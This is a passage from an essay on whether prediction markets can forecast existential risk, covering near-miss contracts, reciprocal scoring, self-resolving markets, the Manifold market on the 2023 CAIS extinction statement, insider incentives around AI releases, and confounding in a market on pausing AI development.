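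*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* also argues that refuge ticket prices may become too low. Traders who overestimate the danger and buy too many tickets lose money every year, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens, and perhaps not even then. The post suggests betting instead on near misses, such as a large meteor that passes between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving nuclear powers, or the rate of nuclear and biotech accidents. These events are survivable and happen more than once, so traders lose money whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk.

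A market on near misses can forecast how often they happen, but not how likely one is to cause extinction. It might correctly predict two serious laboratory leaks next year, but nobody would be paid for knowing whether one leak in a thousand or one in a billion would end humanity. A contract on leaks would also reward a technician who bet on a leak and then caused one. Critics made the same kind of objection to the 2003 terrorism market. A contract on a passing meteor avoids this problem because traders can't change the meteor's path.

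*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes combining several early warning signs, chosen because experts think each is closely linked to the long-run danger and only weakly linked to the others. But the link between these signs and an event that has never happened remains an opinion, and predicting the early signs correctly doesn't show whose opinion to trust.

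A 2022 forecasting tournament brought together 169 participants, made up of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term questions). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved, and accuracy on them had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, and the experts had given it 8.6 percent. Across all the resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the results don't show which group to believe about extinction.

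### Paying forecasters before the outcome

Another approach is to pay forecasters for agreeing with other well-informed people. Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, in which an organizer randomly assigns top forecasters to separate teams and rewards each team for predicting the other's median answer. If the teams can't communicate, the best way to guess what another careful team will conclude is usually to look for the right answer. The teams learn their scores within days, even on a question about 2100.

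*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that pays traders according to its final forecast, q, instead of the actual outcome. People update the forecast one at a time, and the market has a fixed probability of ending after each update. Under the logarithmic scoring that Hanson's market maker uses, a trader who moved the forecast from p to p′ receives b[q ln(p′/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p))]. Suppose b is $100 and Ana raises the forecast from 10 to 20 percent. She earns $8.49 if the final forecast is 25 percent and loses $3.67 if it is 10 percent. The last few forecasters get a flat fee because nobody much better informed comes after them.

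Payments don't depend on whether the disaster happens, so nobody profits by causing it. The organizer can also ask directly how dangerous the next decade would be with a pause in AI development and without one. The organizer pays for both forecasts whatever the government does, which avoids the refunds that distort conditional markets.

These gains depend on strong assumptions. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if forecasters are rational, share the same prior beliefs and have evidence that is independent conditional on the true answer. People who forecast extinction often have different priors. Colbourn and the person who bet €10,000 against him would probably still disagree if each saw the other's evidence.

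Reciprocal scoring also can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. In 2022, a team of superforecasters could have scored well by predicting that another such team would consider an AI gold medal by 2025 very unlikely. Karger and colleagues say that reciprocal scores closely track ordinary accuracy on short-term questions, but nobody can run the same check on extinction.

### The market on the extinction statement

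On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ten days earlier, someone who knew the statement was coming had opened play-money markets on whether a well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

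Manifold later published its own account of the May market. Traders without inside knowledge quickly cut the price from 50 to 10 percent. Firstuserhere, a regular user who worked in AI and suspected that a statement was coming, bought YES, as did the market's creator, Quinesweeper. Some users feared that Quinesweeper, who was new to the site, planned to settle the market falsely, until Manifold promised to correct any false result.

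CAIS privately asked Quinesweeper to delete the market, worried that an early leak would spoil its press plans. Quinesweeper sold the YES position, removed the market from the public listings and asked Manifold on May 23 whether it could delete markets at an organization's request. Manifold answered that it had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets. Quinesweeper then hid some comments, but these steps made other users more curious.

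Meanwhile a user called Hyperion had seen the statement, the list of signatories and the release date, and told two others. All three bet heavily on YES. Hyperion's group and other users flooded the comments with copied text and jokes, and some traders concluded that there was no statement and the price was high only because of the joke. A few insiders agreed not to buy above 55 percent so that they could keep buying cheaply. Jack, one of the site's best forecasters, was 95 percent sure that insiders were trading but thought the date was uncertain, so he bet on NO for May and lost.

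On the last morning Katja Grace, a writer on AI who had signed the statement, raised the price from 59 to 92 percent. She told Manifold that she had stayed up refreshing the page and bet as soon as the statement became public. CAIS announced it on Twitter 24 minutes later.

Several outsiders worked out at least a week in advance that a statement was coming, so the market collected real information. But that information was of little use to them, and the insiders' agreement kept the price close to 50 percent, where it was least informative. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Manifold that the market had created an unnecessary risk. He compared it to rushing out a book, which would not leave readers better informed.

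Manifold apologized to CAIS for the stress but said it would probably keep refusing to delete markets, partly because deletion attracts attention. A reader added that if a site deletes only markets that could reveal a secret, each deletion confirms that a secret exists. Sites therefore have a good reason to screen questions before listing them.

People passed on secrets and misled other traders even though the stakes were small. Firstuserhere's early bets were worth about $3 each, and the largest position bought on the last day was worth about $1,500. CAIS could also have changed the outcome of the May market by publishing two days later, though there is no sign that it considered the bets when it chose the date.

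### Who could bet on a dangerous step

Suppose an exchange lists a contract on whether a particular laboratory will release its next AI model before July, when the laboratory's own safety tests are worrying. Engineers, testers, contractors and officials briefed in advance would know more than the public, and a handful of executives would make the decision. An executive who secretly held 100,000 YES contracts bought at 30 cents would make $70,000 by releasing the model before July and lose $30,000 by waiting.

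A tester who finds a dangerous flaw could profit by buying NO and then reporting it, but one who already held YES would lose money by doing so. Exchanges can bar a laboratory's employees from trading, but it is harder to stop contractors, friends or anyone who uses an offshore site.

Even honest trading could make the forecast event more likely. If informed buyers push a contract on one laboratory's release to 80 cents, a rival may shorten its own tests to release first. A contract on whether a state will attack could be worse, because a government that saw the price jump might strike before its enemy did. Both forecasts would be accurate, but publishing them would make the world more dangerous. Karger and colleagues recommend screening out questions whose answers would help bad actors, and questions like these should probably be among the first excluded.

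### A market on whether to pause

A government could ask traders whether pausing AI development would reduce the risk of human extinction. It would have to settle the bets on an event people would survive, such as an AI accident that kills at least 100 people within ten years.

Governments are more likely to pause when the warning signs are strong. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the signs are strong. The chance of an accident is then 20 percent without a pause and 10 percent with one. If the signs are weak, the chances are 2 percent and 1 percent. A pause halves the danger either way. But if the government pauses in 80 percent of the strong cases and only 5 percent of the weak ones, an accident follows 8.9 percent of pauses and 3.5 percent of decisions to continue. Correct prices would make pausing look more than twice as dangerous as continuing, for the same reason that hidden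 bad news made firing a chief executive look costly. Srinivasan and colleagues give a similar example from public health, in which an effective treatment seems to raise mortality because politicians adopt it only when many people are dying.

Traders also have little reason to correct a wrong price if they expect a refund, as a commenter on *Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* points out.

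Settling the bets on prosperity would add another bias, since traders care only about futures in which they can collect. Suppose that continuing development leads to a welfare index of 150 with 60 percent probability, 100 with 20 percent probability, and extinction with 20 percent probability, while a pause leads to 120 for certain. A contract on the index if development continues would be worth (0.6 × 150 + 0.2 × 100)/0.8, or 137.5, because traders would ignore extinction, so the market would favor continuing. If extinction counted as zero, the average would be 110, which is lower than the index under a pause.

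Letting the market decide would be reckless here, because the government would have to continue even if a laboratory reported a disaster after the market closed.

Random choices would remove the first bias, but they would be far more dangerous here than in choosing between two contractors. Suppose continuing despite strong warnings adds a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. A rule that makes the government continue in 1 percent of such cases then adds a 0.1 percent chance of extinction, or about 8 million deaths on average in a world of 8 billion. The government could randomize only in the safe direction, by sometimes pausing when it would otherwise continue. But this would show the effect of a pause when warnings are weak, and the government most needs to know what happens when they are strong.

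Nobody could check the market's record either, because a national decision to pause might happen only once, whereas a company can test its forecasts of weekly car sales every week. In the comments on *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, Anders_H says that political questions in general often concern one-off events affecting a whole country and are very hard to study in a trial.

Extinction is the extreme case, because people can only examine a record in which humanity survived. If traders put the annual risk at 1 percent when it is really 3 percent, humanity still has about a 5 percent chance of surviving a century. The survivors would not see the error and would have reason to think the traders had been too pessimistic.

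### Questions that markets could answer

Markets could still help with narrower questions that bear on extinction. The best questions settle within a few years, pay out in a world where people can spend the money, and depend on events that traders can't easily cause. A good example is how many large asteroids astronomers will detect passing close to the Earth. Whether a legislature will pass an AI safety law is a reasonable one, though legislators shouldn't bet on it.

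Markets on AI progress are harder to protect from insiders, because a laboratory can train a model for a particular test and its staff know the score before anyone else. Using several tests run by outsiders would reduce both problems, as using several weather stations would have done in Paris. The forecasts could be valuable, since forecasters in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Karger and colleagues argue that forecasts only one to five years ahead could still save a great many lives.

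Manifold's account suggests asking whether anyone could act on a market's answer. Instead of a market on when the next statement would appear, it proposes one on whether a statement released in a given month would prompt discussion in the US government. The answer might help the organizers choose a date. But the question is conditional on the month of release, and the organizers would probably choose a month when officials were already interested, so the market's price would need the same caution as the price in a market on a pause.

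The bets could also be small, with the traders' reasons published alongside the price. Officials would then treat the price as one opinion among several, and a laboratory or campaign group would gain less by distorting it. But exchanges have little interest in small markets on long-term questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* notes that the problems with long-term, conditional and hard-to-settle questions have potential solutions, but asks why anyone would bother when sports betting is booming. A government or charity that wanted these forecasts would have to pay for them, and might get better value from a tournament with fixed prizes.
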